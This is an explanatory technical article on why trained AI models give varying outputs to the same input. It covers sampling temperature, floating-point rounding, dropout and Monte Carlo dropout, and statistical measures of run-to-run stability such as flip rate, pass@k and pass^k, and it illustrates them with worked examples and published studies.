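# Robustness of Trained Models to Their Own Internal Randomness

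## What is random inside a trained model, and what does tolerating it mean?

A trained AI model can give different outputs to the same input, even when its weights (the numbers learned in training) have not changed. This variation is called internal randomness, and it arises inside the model or in the hardware and software that run it. A model tolerates its internal randomness when its outputs vary but the thing a user cares about (the answer, the decision, whether a task succeeds) rarely changes.

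The variation is easiest to see with true-or-false questions. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true. In the mid-2025 round, which used the small model GPT-5 mini, ChatGPT was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. On the remaining 13% or so, it gave both answers. Cicek says in Washington State University's *AI gets a D* that "there were several cases where there were five true, five false." Asking one of those questions twice gives roughly an even chance of two different answers. The percentages come from one small model and an unusual kind of question, in which the "truth" was whatever the published study had found, so they are a poor guide to how often other models change their answers.

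### From the input to the next word

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives an array of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and hands the result on. Engineers call the numbers that travel between layers activations, and one complete trip from input to output a forward pass. In a language model the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What comes out at the far end is one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula:

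$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

Here y_i is the logit of token i, N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T is the temperature. If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature changes them to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and doubling it changes them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not their ranking, because the ratio between two probabilities is e^((y_i − y_j)/T).

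The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, which *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. It appends the token to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text. An unlikely draw early on therefore changes the input to every later pass, and two answers that first differ at the tenth word may never converge.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction to skip the draw and take the most probable token every time. This is greedy decoding. In the notation of Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, the token at step t is

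$$y_t = \arg\max_w \, p_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

that is, whichever word w is most probable after the prompt x and the tokens so far. (The θ stands for the weights.) On a machine with perfectly exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would print the same text for the same prompt forever. Not every user can ask for it, though. OpenAI offers no temperature setting for GPT-5, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, accepts the setting for its reasoning model R1 and ignores it, according to the company documentation that *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes.

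### Where chance comes in

Chance can enter this process at three points: in the activations, in the choice of token, and in the arithmetic.

Noise in the activations is something engineers add on purpose, and usually for training only. The best-known form is dropout. On each training pass the software picks some activations at random and sets them to zero, so that the network cannot lean too heavily on any single one. Scardapane (2024), in *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland*, a textbook, describes the hoped-for result as layers with a good amount of redundancy. If p is the probability of dropping a value, an activation h becomes

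$$\tilde h = \frac{m\,h}{1-p}, \qquad m = 0 \text{ with probability } p, \quad m = 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average activation unchanged. With p = 0.25, an activation of 3 becomes 4 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, which averages to 3. (Some texts use p for the probability of *keeping* a value, and then the divisor is p.) The correction is exact for a single layer but only approximate for a whole network, because later layers apply non-linear functions, and averaging such a function's outputs generally gives a different result from applying the function to the average input.

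Standard practice is to switch dropout off after training. Because the rescaling has already been done, the dropout layer then passes its input through unchanged. In the PyTorch library, a single flag controls this, so a finished model has dropout noise only if someone leaves the flag in its training position. Monte Carlo dropout does this deliberately, running the model many times and using the average and spread of the outputs. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each activation instead of setting some activations to zero. An activation h becomes h + ε, with ε drawn from the bell curve N(0, σ²).

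Chatbot users encounter noise every day in the random choice of the next token. This noise is also deliberate, and developers can limit it in several ways besides temperature. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold.

Differences in rounding are unplanned, and Joshi and colleagues call them implementation randomness, as opposed to the intentional randomness of sampling. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with three-digit arithmetic, in which 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4. Rounding makes the order of addition matter. For example, a computer returns 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) −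 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A forward pass contains an enormous number of sums, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing at that moment. Engineers call this dependence a lack of batch invariance.

The discrepancies are tiny, so they change a greedy choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model continuing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" assigns "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A slightly different order of addition swaps the two probabilities, so greedy decoding picks "butter" and the model generates the rest of the recipe from there. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore warns researchers not to treat temperature zero as a guarantee of reproducibility.

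Rounding also affects sampled text, because it shifts the probabilities from which the software draws. In tests across several graphics processors, models and batch sizes, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 moved significantly while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The softmax formula predicts this pattern, since a small change δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ/T, which is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. Fixing the seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, can make the draws repeatable but does not prevent these shifts. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) points out that two runs with the same input and seed may still differ in their bits because they add numbers in a different order.

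One notation covers all these cases. Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, write f(x; ξ) for a model's output on input x under the noise realization ξ, one particular draw of the randomness. They had dropout and related methods in mind, where each ξ produces a "child" model from a "parent" model. With dropout, ξ is the set of zeros and ones that determines which activations are kept. With sampling, it is the series of random numbers used to make the draws, and with rounding, it is the order in which the hardware added the numbers. The rounding case stretches the idea a little, because Bachman and colleagues assume a noise process that one can sample at will, and people outside a data center cannot sample its load, which can affect the order of addition.

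### Changed inputs and retrained models

Varying ξ is a different experiment from varying x. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish consistency, which is tested by repeating a task under identical conditions, from robustness, which is tested by changing the conditions. A system that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" has a robustness problem, and it may fail on the second phrasing in every run.

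Training has its own randomness, in the starting weights and the order of the examples. Models trained with different seeds have different weights, so they are different functions f. Comparing them shows how much the result of training varies by chance, but not how much either model's output varies when it is run twice. A provider that replaces a model without changing its name or announcing the update also changes f. This makes commercial systems harder to study, because from the outside an update can look like noise in a single model.

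The line between the input and the model's internal randomness is partly a matter of convention. Bachman and colleagues observe that adding a first layer that only copies the input turns noise on the input into noise in the model. A similar ambiguity causes much of the confusion over rounding. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server can be deterministic as a function of *all* the requests it receives and still look random to each person who sends one. For that person, x is the prompt alone, and everyone else's requests are part of ξ.

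### How closely two outputs can agree

Suppose the same input has produced f(x; ξ) and f(x; ξ′). The two may agree at any of four levels:

- Identical bits: every number matches to the last binary digit, including any probabilities that the model returns.
- Identical text: the wording matches character for character, whatever happened in the arithmetic underneath.
- Same answer: the wording differs, but the option, number or verdict in it is the same.
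- Same practical result: whatever the user wanted done gets done equally well, possibly by way of different content.

A model's answers can agree far more often than its texts do. Atil and colleagues gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, 250 logic puzzles ten times each at temperature zero. The ten texts were identical for 36.8% of the puzzles, and the ten answers agreed for 99.6%. *Wrong and More Confident* reports a smaller example, in which two requests to R1 returned the same correct value with derivations that differed token by token.

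*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five commercial models that choose between two options and report a probability for the choice, sending each model the same 50 items twice. Four models made the same decision every time, and the fifth did so in 96% of cases. Only one returned exactly the same probabilities, and for the others the probability changed by 0.007 to 0.039 on average. Someone who reads only the decision can ignore these changes, but a company that sends every case with a probability below a cutoff to a human reviewer can't entirely ignore them, because a case near the cutoff will sometimes be sent to review on one run and not on another.

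*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* used GPT-5 to write test cases for 43 software requirements in three separate runs. About 96% of the test cases succeeded in each run. For 33 of the requirements, all three runs produced the same number of valid cases, though the cases themselves could differ.

Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next, and two outputs with the same answer can lead to different practical results. Atil and colleagues note that a person easily sees that "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" agree, while a program that has to extract the letter may fail on one of them. Runs with the same outcome can also differ in ways that matter. Rabanser and colleagues study agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a database. They measure separately whether repeated runs have the same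 outcome and whether they take similar actions, since an auditor may need the actions to be predictable too.

Joshi and colleagues add the notion of distributional reproducibility, which compares collections of runs instead of pairs. A model has it if its outputs keep the same frequencies from one collection to the next. For example, a model that calls a claim true in 70% of runs this week and 70% next week is reproducible in this sense, even though any two of its answers may differ. They consider this a better goal than bit-identical outputs, in a paper that openly advocates against deterministic inference.

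### Determinism, tolerance and correctness

Determinism means that f(x; ξ) is exactly the same for every ξ that can occur. Tolerance requires a choice first. Pick the property that matters, say the final answer, and write g for the operation that reads it off the output. The model tolerates its randomness on input x if

$$\Pr_{\xi,\xi'}\big[\,g(f(x;\xi)) = g(f(x;\xi'))\,\big]$$

is close to 1 for two independent draws. How close is close enough depends on the use. For researchers who classify historical documents with language models, *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* suggests the standard of a conscientious research assistant, who would label nearly everything the same way the second time and occasionally slip.

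An engineer can make a system deterministic without making the model more tolerant. With greedy decoding and a fixed order of addition, the model would print "eggs" in the recipe every time. But the two words would still be nearly tied, so a different graphics chip or software library might make it print "butter" every time. Tolerance is how well the model handles noise when it is present, and a tolerant model may well phrase the same answer in many ways.

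Neither property makes an answer right. Suppose two models each judge the same false claim ten times. The stable model answers "true" every time, so it is always wrong, and repeating the question won't reveal the error. The unstable model answers "false" nine times and "true" once, so it is right 90% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers from the unstable model raises that to 97.2% if the runs are independent (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1).

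The stable and wrong model is no mere classroom figure. ChatGPT's ten identical wrong answers on 13.9% of the hypotheses are an instance, and a strong lean towards "true" probably accounts for many of them: on hypotheses that the original studies had not supported, Cicek and colleagues found it right only 16.4% of the time. A program that printed "true" whatever the question would be perfectly stable. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found the same pattern in a scientific task, where three language models had to select genes that passed a statistical threshold. Their selections barely changed from run to run, yet some had no gene in common with those of DESeq2, the statistical program that served as the reference. (An empty selection also counts as zero overlap, so not all of these were lists of wrong genes.)

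Stability is some evidence of correctness. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found across 8,000 agent runs that agents which behaved consistently on a task were more often right. Part of this is due to difficulty, since easy tasks produce both consistent behavior and right answers. On hard tasks, agents behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the automatic scorer marked 52 of them wrong. Roughly 30% of those 52 were right answers marked wrong because of unfamiliar wording, which leaves about 36 of the 61 that were actually wrong.

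## How is stability across repeated runs measured?

Two models can have the same average score on a benchmark but differ in how stable their results are. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, each of which ends in success or failure. Model A always solves the same 80 tasks and never solves the other 20, while Model B solves every task with probability 0.8, independently on each attempt. Both average 80%, so a leaderboard would rank them equally. But A's users would get the same result each time they repeated a task, while B's users would see about one attempt in five fail, with no way to predict which.

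Let p_i be the probability that a model solves task i, over all possible noise realizations ξ. For model A, p_i is 1 on 80 tasks and 0 on the other 20, while for model B it is 0.8 on every task. The benchmark score is the average of the p_i, and infinitely many sets of p_i have the same average. Stability measures summarize the individual p_i in different ways.

### Flips, retries and streaks

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose answer, or whose correctness, changes from run to run. For two runs, the chance that task i switches between success and failure is 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is 0 for every one of A's tasks and 0.32 for every one of B's. The number of runs has to be part of the definition. If a task counts as flipped as soon as any run differs from the others, B's flip rate is 67% over five runs and 89% over ten, although the model is the same. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026),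 in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, use a version that depends much less on the number of runs. For each input they compute

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of times the most common answer occurred}}{\text{total number of answers}}$$

and then average over the inputs. Seven answers of "true" and three of "false" give 0.3. Applied to success and failure, this version gives B about 0.19 over five runs and approaches 0.2 as the runs accumulate.

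Two other measures ask what happens over k attempts at the same task. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If the attempts are independent, then for task i

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p_i)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p_i^{\,k}$$

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) traces the usual estimator of pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code, and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service agents. Each metric suits the setting it came from. A programmer with automatic tests can generate five programs and keep one that passes, so pass@5 is close to what matters. A customer gets one attempt, and a company with thousands of customers needs nearly all of those attempts to work. Even where retries are possible,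 they may not be worthwhile, since a long task may use a lot of time and computing power before it fails.

For a whole benchmark, one computes the measure for each task and then averages the results. Raising the average score to the fifth power instead gives 33% for both models, which is correct for B but far too low for A, whose pass^5 is 80%.

Outcome consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues use for agents, is (2p_i − 1)², again averaged over tasks. It equals 1 when a task always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The formula expands to 1 − 4p_i(1 − p_i), which is 1 minus twice the two-run flip rate, so either measure can be calculated from the other. A model that fails every task on every run also scores 1, so outcome consistency means little without the average score.

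| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks whose result changes between two runs | 0% | 32% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A and B are the extreme cases. Because p^k is a convex function of p, no model that averages 80% can have a pass^5 above A's or below B's, or a pass@5 below A's or above B's. Real systems fall between the two. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 software bugs in the benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified. One agent, built on the model Devstral-2, solved 63.5% on average, with a pass^5 of 49.1% and a pass@5 of 76.2%. A type B model with that average would have a pass^5 of about 10% and a pass@5 of about 99%, so this agent was much nearer to type A. Another agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, averaged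 34.4%, with a pass^5 of 15.5% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. A type B model with that average would have a pass^5 of 0.5% and a pass@5 of 88%.

### What a handful of runs can show

Evaluators can't observe p_i directly, so they run the task n times and count c successes. The simplest approach, called a plug-in estimate, is to substitute c/n for p_i. This works well for the average score, but it biases any measure that squares p_i or raises it to a higher power, because chance variation in c/n no longer cancels out.

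Outcome consistency shows the problem clearly. Suppose a task is a coin flip, so that its true consistency is 0, and an evaluator runs it five times. Five runs can't split evenly. A 3–2 split gives a plug-in score of 0.04, a 4–1 split gives 0.36 and a clean sweep gives 1. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average 0.2. In general, if C is the true consistency, the plug-in score averages

$$C\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)+\frac{1}{n}$$

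so five runs turn B's 0.36 into 0.49 and leave A's 1 where it was. Rabanser and colleagues use five runs and the plug-in formula. Since the distortion is the same straight-line function for every system, their procedure does not favor one agent over another on average, but it shrinks the true differences by a fifth. A reader can undo it by subtracting 0.2 from a published average and dividing by 0.8, provided the runs were independent. The authors also acknowledge that an earlier preprint had a mistake in its outcome-consistency calculation, so figures quoted from that version need checking.

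An evaluator who has the raw counts can avoid the bias with

$$\hat C = 1-\frac{4c(n-c)}{n(n-1)}$$

A 3–2 split scores −0.2, which makes no sense as a description of a single task. Over many tasks, the negative values offset the positive values from tasks where all runs agreed by chance, so a benchmark whose outcomes are all random with even odds correctly averages 0.

For pass@k and pass^k the standard estimators take every possible selection of k runs out of the n observed ones. They report the share of selections that contain at least one success, or nothing but successes:

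$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol with n above k stands for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that their estimates would average out to the true value over many repeats of the whole experiment, but the estimate from any one experiment can still be far from it.

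*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The paper interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 0.8, however, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The formula is correct on average, but an evaluator with a single set of ten runs sees only one of several possible estimates. With a true rate of 0.8, the estimate is 100% about 11% of the time, 20% about 27% of the time, 2.2% about 30% of the time and zero otherwise, which averages to 16.8%.

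Raising the observed success rate, c/n, to the eighth power overestimates the chance of eight straight successes on average, because lucky counts raise the estimate more than unlucky counts lower it. In this example it gives the right answer, 0.8⁸ or 16.8%, only because the ten runs happened to contain exactly eight successes. Over many sets of ten runs from the same agent, the estimate would average 28.7%. For a single task, a range is more informative. After eight successes in ten runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 49% to 94%, and raising those limits to the eighth power gives 0.3% to 63%, which is too wide a range to tell us much about the chance of eight straight successes.

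Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimator of pass^k, which follows from how much two randomly chosen sets of k runs overlap:

$$\operatorname{Var}=\Big(\sum_{r=0}^{k}h_r\,p_i^{\,2k-r}\Big)-p_i^{\,2k}$$

Here h_r is the probability that the two sets have exactly r runs in common. Two sets of eight from the same ten runs share six runs with probability 28/45, seven with probability 16/45 and all eight with probability 1/45. (Replacing p_i by 1 − p_i gives the variance for pass@k.) For eight out of ten runs at p = 0.8, the unbiased estimator has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, nearly twice the quantity being estimated. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces the standard error to 3 points. The plug-in estimate has a similar spread, but its bias of about 12 points doesn't shrink with more tasks. The unbiased estimator is therefore better for benchmark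 averages, but neither is very reliable for a single task.

Results in *AgentWorld* show that a single run can change pass^8 substantially. Agarwal and colleagues tested a customer-support agent that checked whether a refund was allowed. They ran 16 trials with each of several simulated customers and report pass^8 values from 23% to 50%. Fourteen successes out of 16 give 23%, and fifteen give 50%, so one more failed run accounts for the whole gap.

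When all n runs succeed, or all fail, the usual estimate of the standard error is exactly zero, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, even though the runs don't establish that the true probability of success is 1 or 0. A model that fails 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting through ten runs without a failure, so it takes many more runs to show that a dangerous failure is rare.

### The error bar on a benchmark score

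A benchmark score can be off because the model was lucky or unlucky in its runs, and because the benchmark's authors might have picked other tasks. Suppose there are M tasks with n runs each, and treat the tasks as random draws from some larger population. Then the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{w}{Mn}$$

where τ² is the variance of the p_i between tasks and w is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance within a task. The standard error is the square root of the total. More runs shrink only the second term, and more tasks shrink both.

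Model A has τ² = 0.16 and w = 0. Model B has τ² = 0 and w = 0.16. With one run per task, both therefore have a standard error of √(0.16/100), or 4 percentage points. This is no coincidence. For results that are either success or failure, τ² + w always equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate, so the standard error of a single-run score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{M}}$$

regardless of how the variance divides between tasks and runs. By the same token, a single run per task can't reveal whether a model is more like A or more like B.

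With ten runs per task, B's standard error falls to 1.3 points, while A's stays at 4 because rerunning A adds no information. Anyone who cares only about these 100 tasks can drop the first term. A's score is then exactly 80% every time, while B's single-run score varies with a standard deviation of 4 points.

The measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this split for real agents. For a score of 63.5% on 500 tasks, the single-run formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while the Devstral-2 agent's ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The ratio of the squares of 1.1 and 2.2 suggests that about a quarter of the variance came from randomness in the runs and the rest from differences between tasks. For the DeepSWE-preview agent, the standard error is 2.1 points and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the share from the runs is about half. Ten scores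 give only an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation, and some of the randomness may come from the agent's software environment rather than the model.

Milletarì and Kundu credit the variance formula to Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which they also cite for the complaint that benchmark reports tend to give a single best score without stating its uncertainty. The formula is the law of total variance, a much older textbook result, and Miller's paper is one of a series urging language-model researchers to use it. Several later papers address cases that the simple version handles poorly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in 2025 against using the usual bell-curve intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, where they can be too narrow. In 2026, Hariri and colleagues proposed a Bayesian alternative to ranking models by pass@k, and Dewasurendra examined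 how far researchers can extrapolate pass@k beyond the number of attempts they have run.

In a paper dated November 2026, Milletarì and Kundu carry the uncertainty through a hierarchy in which runs belong to tasks, and tasks belong to scenarios such as retail or banking support. The same formula applies at each level, averaging the units from the level below. They warn against pooling all the runs as if each were a separate task. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the pooled calculation gave a standard error of 2.5 points and the hierarchical one gave 7.3. Additional runs shrank the pooled figure further, although the evaluator still had data on only 20 tasks. Model A is the extreme case, since pooling ten runs of each of 100 tasks would give a standard error of 1.3 points when the real one is 4.

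Comparing two systems on the same tasks gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because much of the variation in task difficulty cancels out. Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after additional training on business tasks. In the banking scenario, the success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, each with a standard error of 3 points or slightly more, but the standard error of the 14.5-point gap was only 1.2. Of the 104 tasks, 69 improved and 28 got worse. Across all five scenarios, the two versions did not differ significantly on pass@5 and pass@20, while the trained version had higher estimates of pass^5 and pass^20. They conclude that training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, which could not have been distinguished from an ability to solve new tasks using the average alone.

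By the standard formula, a comparison needs about 15.7σ²/δ² runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, where σ is the standard deviation of single-run scores. With σ = 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs and a difference of 1 point takes 36. Many published improvements are of that size and are based on one run. The formula leaves out the between-task term, so even 36 runs show only which system is better on those 500 tasks, not whether it is also better on other software bugs.

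### Steady averages, changing answers

Between two runs of B, about 32 tasks change their result, but the changes go both ways and the score typically moves by only a few points. Fang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in diffusion language models in April 2026. A diffusion model starts with a fully masked text, predicts all the tokens in parallel and refines the result step by step, instead of writing one token after another. The researchers tested two versions of one such model, the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, on three question-answering and two programming benchmarks.

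The study kept the random seeds fixed and varied one setting at a time, rather than repeating identical runs. Some settings are details of how the computation is run, including the type of graphics processor, the number format and the batch size. Others are choices about the method, such as how many refinement steps to take or how many random samples to combine into one answer. The flip rates therefore reflect both rounding effects and deliberate changes in procedure. They measure how often answers depend on the configuration, not how often they would change if a user asked again.

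On question answering, machinery settings barely moved the averages. Across three number formats, LLaDA's accuracy on a set of school science questions stayed near 44.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but individual answers changed. When asked what is likely where winds blow from the ocean to the shore, the model chose "cold temperatures" in two 16-bit formats and "frequent hurricanes" in an 8-bit format. The correct answer is "heavier rainfall", so the change had no effect on accuracy. On a question about why the Earth's lower mantle is so rigid, the model gave three different wrong answers as the number of random samples rose from 8 to 256. By the formula above, both questions have a flip rate of one third.

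Average scores were not always steady. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, LLaDA's score varied with the number of refinement steps, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points around a mean of 15.4%.

The paper's most prominent statistic, a "sample-level" standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, appears to reflect mainly the between-task spread τ². Fang and colleagues contrast it with the tiny variation of the averages and take the contrast as evidence of hidden instability. But a column of ones and zeros with mean μ has a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)) even if nothing ever flips, so Model A, which is perfectly stable, would score 0.4. When the researchers switched between two types of graphics processor, LLaDA's average on the WinoGrande benchmark was 73.48% both times. The formula predicts 0.441 for a model with no flips, and the paper reports 0.440. Where the averages moved most,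 as when the number of random samples changed, the sample-level figure was lower than the formula predicts, whereas a measure of instability should be higher. The case for hidden flips rests on the flip rates and the individual examples, which do support it.

The authors also divide the variation into a part due to which setting someone changes and a part due to the value chosen for it. For LLaDA, the choice of setting accounted for about 80% of the variation on the programming benchmarks and 49% to 60% on question answering. They conclude that programming is more sensitive to the kind of setting. However, they varied the number of refinement steps only on programming tasks and the number of random samples only on questions, so the percentages come from different experiments.

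### Same words, same meaning, same result

All of these measures depend on the level at which an evaluator checks for agreement. Comparing the wording takes little work and no judgment, but it can overstate or understate agreement. "The payment went through" and "The payment never went through" share four of five words but mean opposite things. "Your refund is on its way" tells the customer much the same thing as "We have sent the money back", though the two have no words in common.

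The mismatch is larger for agents because their runs are so long. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded where two runs of the same task first differ, which was typically within the first 1% of the text. This position doesn't measure how far apart the runs end up. By that standard no agent is stable, yet the one built on Devstral-2 solved about half the tasks in all five runs. Conversely, two runs of another agent matched word for word through 93 tokens of reasoning, then diverged over whether to "search for" a piece of code or "check" it, and one ended in a working repair while the other failed.

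Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent's actions across runs, instead of its words, in two ways. One compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two sets of frequencies. The other compares the order of the actions, by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other and dividing by the length of the longer one. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file, edits it and runs the tests in one run, and in another opens the file before searching but otherwise does the same. The frequencies match, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of four actions, so the second score is 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues also score how consistent resource use is, by dividing the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, averaging these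 ratios and taking e to the power of minus the result. An agent with only one recorded resource, whose standard deviation is half its mean, scores 0.61.

A person or another language model has to judge whether two outputs mean the same thing or whether a conversation went well, and their standard may differ from the one that matters to the user. Agarwal and colleagues tested a customer-support agent with a simulated impatient customer who wanted to see recent transactions. A language model judge scored the conversation 0.685, just under the pass mark of 0.70, mainly because it rated the task incomplete. The researchers then ran the same customer type and task 16 more times, checking only whether the agent reached the required end state, and it succeeded every time. On the refund task, the judge passed the conversations, but the agent sometimes failed to reach the end state in the reruns.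 Part of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs, because the two checks scored different conversations and a different model played the customer in the reruns.

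## What happens when dropout is left on after training?

Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, because users want the network's best single answer and each random mask removes some of the information the network uses to produce it. Leaving dropout on is an easy way to add noise to a trained model. Researchers do this mainly to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, and sometimes to measure how much disruption a network tolerates.

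### One network in place of many

A layer of 50 units contains 2⁵⁰ sub-networks, about a quadrillion, one for each pattern of kept and dropped units. They share weights, so training with dropout improves them together. The natural prediction would be the average of their outputs, but nobody can compute that average for a network of realistic size. Engineers instead run the full network once and rely on the rescaling to bring its output close to the average.

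A small example shows why the average output with dropout on can differ from the output with dropout off. Suppose a unit receives two activations, both equal to 1. It subtracts the second from the first and returns the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise (the ReLU function). With dropout off, the unit returns 0. With a drop probability of 0.5, each activation becomes 0 or 2, which gives four equally likely patterns. Three of them return 0, and the pattern that keeps only the first activation returns 2, so the average is 0.5. At a drop probability of 0.1, the average is 0.1, so the gap is smaller when the drop probability is lower.

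The case for using the full network anyway is empirical. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, credit it to the 2014 dropout paper by Srivastava and colleagues. In their own regression experiments, averaging many random passes gave lower errors than one pass through the full network. The full network is therefore a substitute for the average that takes less computation, and certain training methods can bring their predictions closer together.

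### From spread to uncertainty

Gal and Ghahramani's main proposal was Monte Carlo dropout, which uses the spread of the random passes as well as their average. From T passes with masks ξ_1 to ξ_T, the user computes

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x;\xi_t), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(x)\approx\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x;\xi_t)^2-\bar f(x)^2$$

The prediction is the average of the outputs from all the passes. Its variance has two parts. One is a constant, 1/τ, for noise in the data. The other is the sample variance of the passes, which is meant to capture what the network has not learned. The method works on a network already trained with dropout, without changing it, and the passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used up to 1,000 passes for their graphs but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

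Their best-known demonstration used a small network that reads handwritten digits. They rotated an image of a 1 through twelve positions and ran each image through the network 100 times with dropout on. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the upright digit, the scores for the classes stayed well apart in all 100 passes. Near the middle of the rotation they overlapped, and the probability of a 5 varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A single pass with dropout off could have returned "5" with high confidence. A post office could instead use the spread across passes to identify uncertain readings and send those letters to a person.

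For classification, they suggest measuring the disagreement with the entropy of the predictions or the variation ratio, which is Fang and colleagues' flip rate computed over the passes. A high flip rate is interpreted as instability, but a high variation ratio is interpreted as a useful warning that the model's prediction is uncertain.

### Is the spread Bayesian?

Bayesian statistics treats a network's weights as unknown, and the posterior is their probability distribution given the data. Gal and Ghahramani argued that training with dropout approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of unknown functions. If so, the spread of outputs across dropout runs should narrow as evidence accumulates and widen where the data are uninformative.

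It doesn't reliably narrow. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that duplicating the training data any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The simplest case takes a few lines. Let a network have one weight w and one input, always 1, and let every measurement of the target also be 1. With drop probability p, the output is w/(1 − p) if the mask keeps the input and 0 if it doesn't. The expected squared error is

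$$\frac{w^2}{1-p}-2w+1$$

which is smallest at w = 1 − p. The trained network therefore outputs 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p. For p = 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.3, whether the network learned from one measurement or a million. A Bayesian's uncertainty about w would shrink with the square root of the number of measurements. Osband and colleagues call their lemma somewhat contrived, and they note that later versions of dropout tune the rate from the data. With a fixed rate, though, the objection holds.

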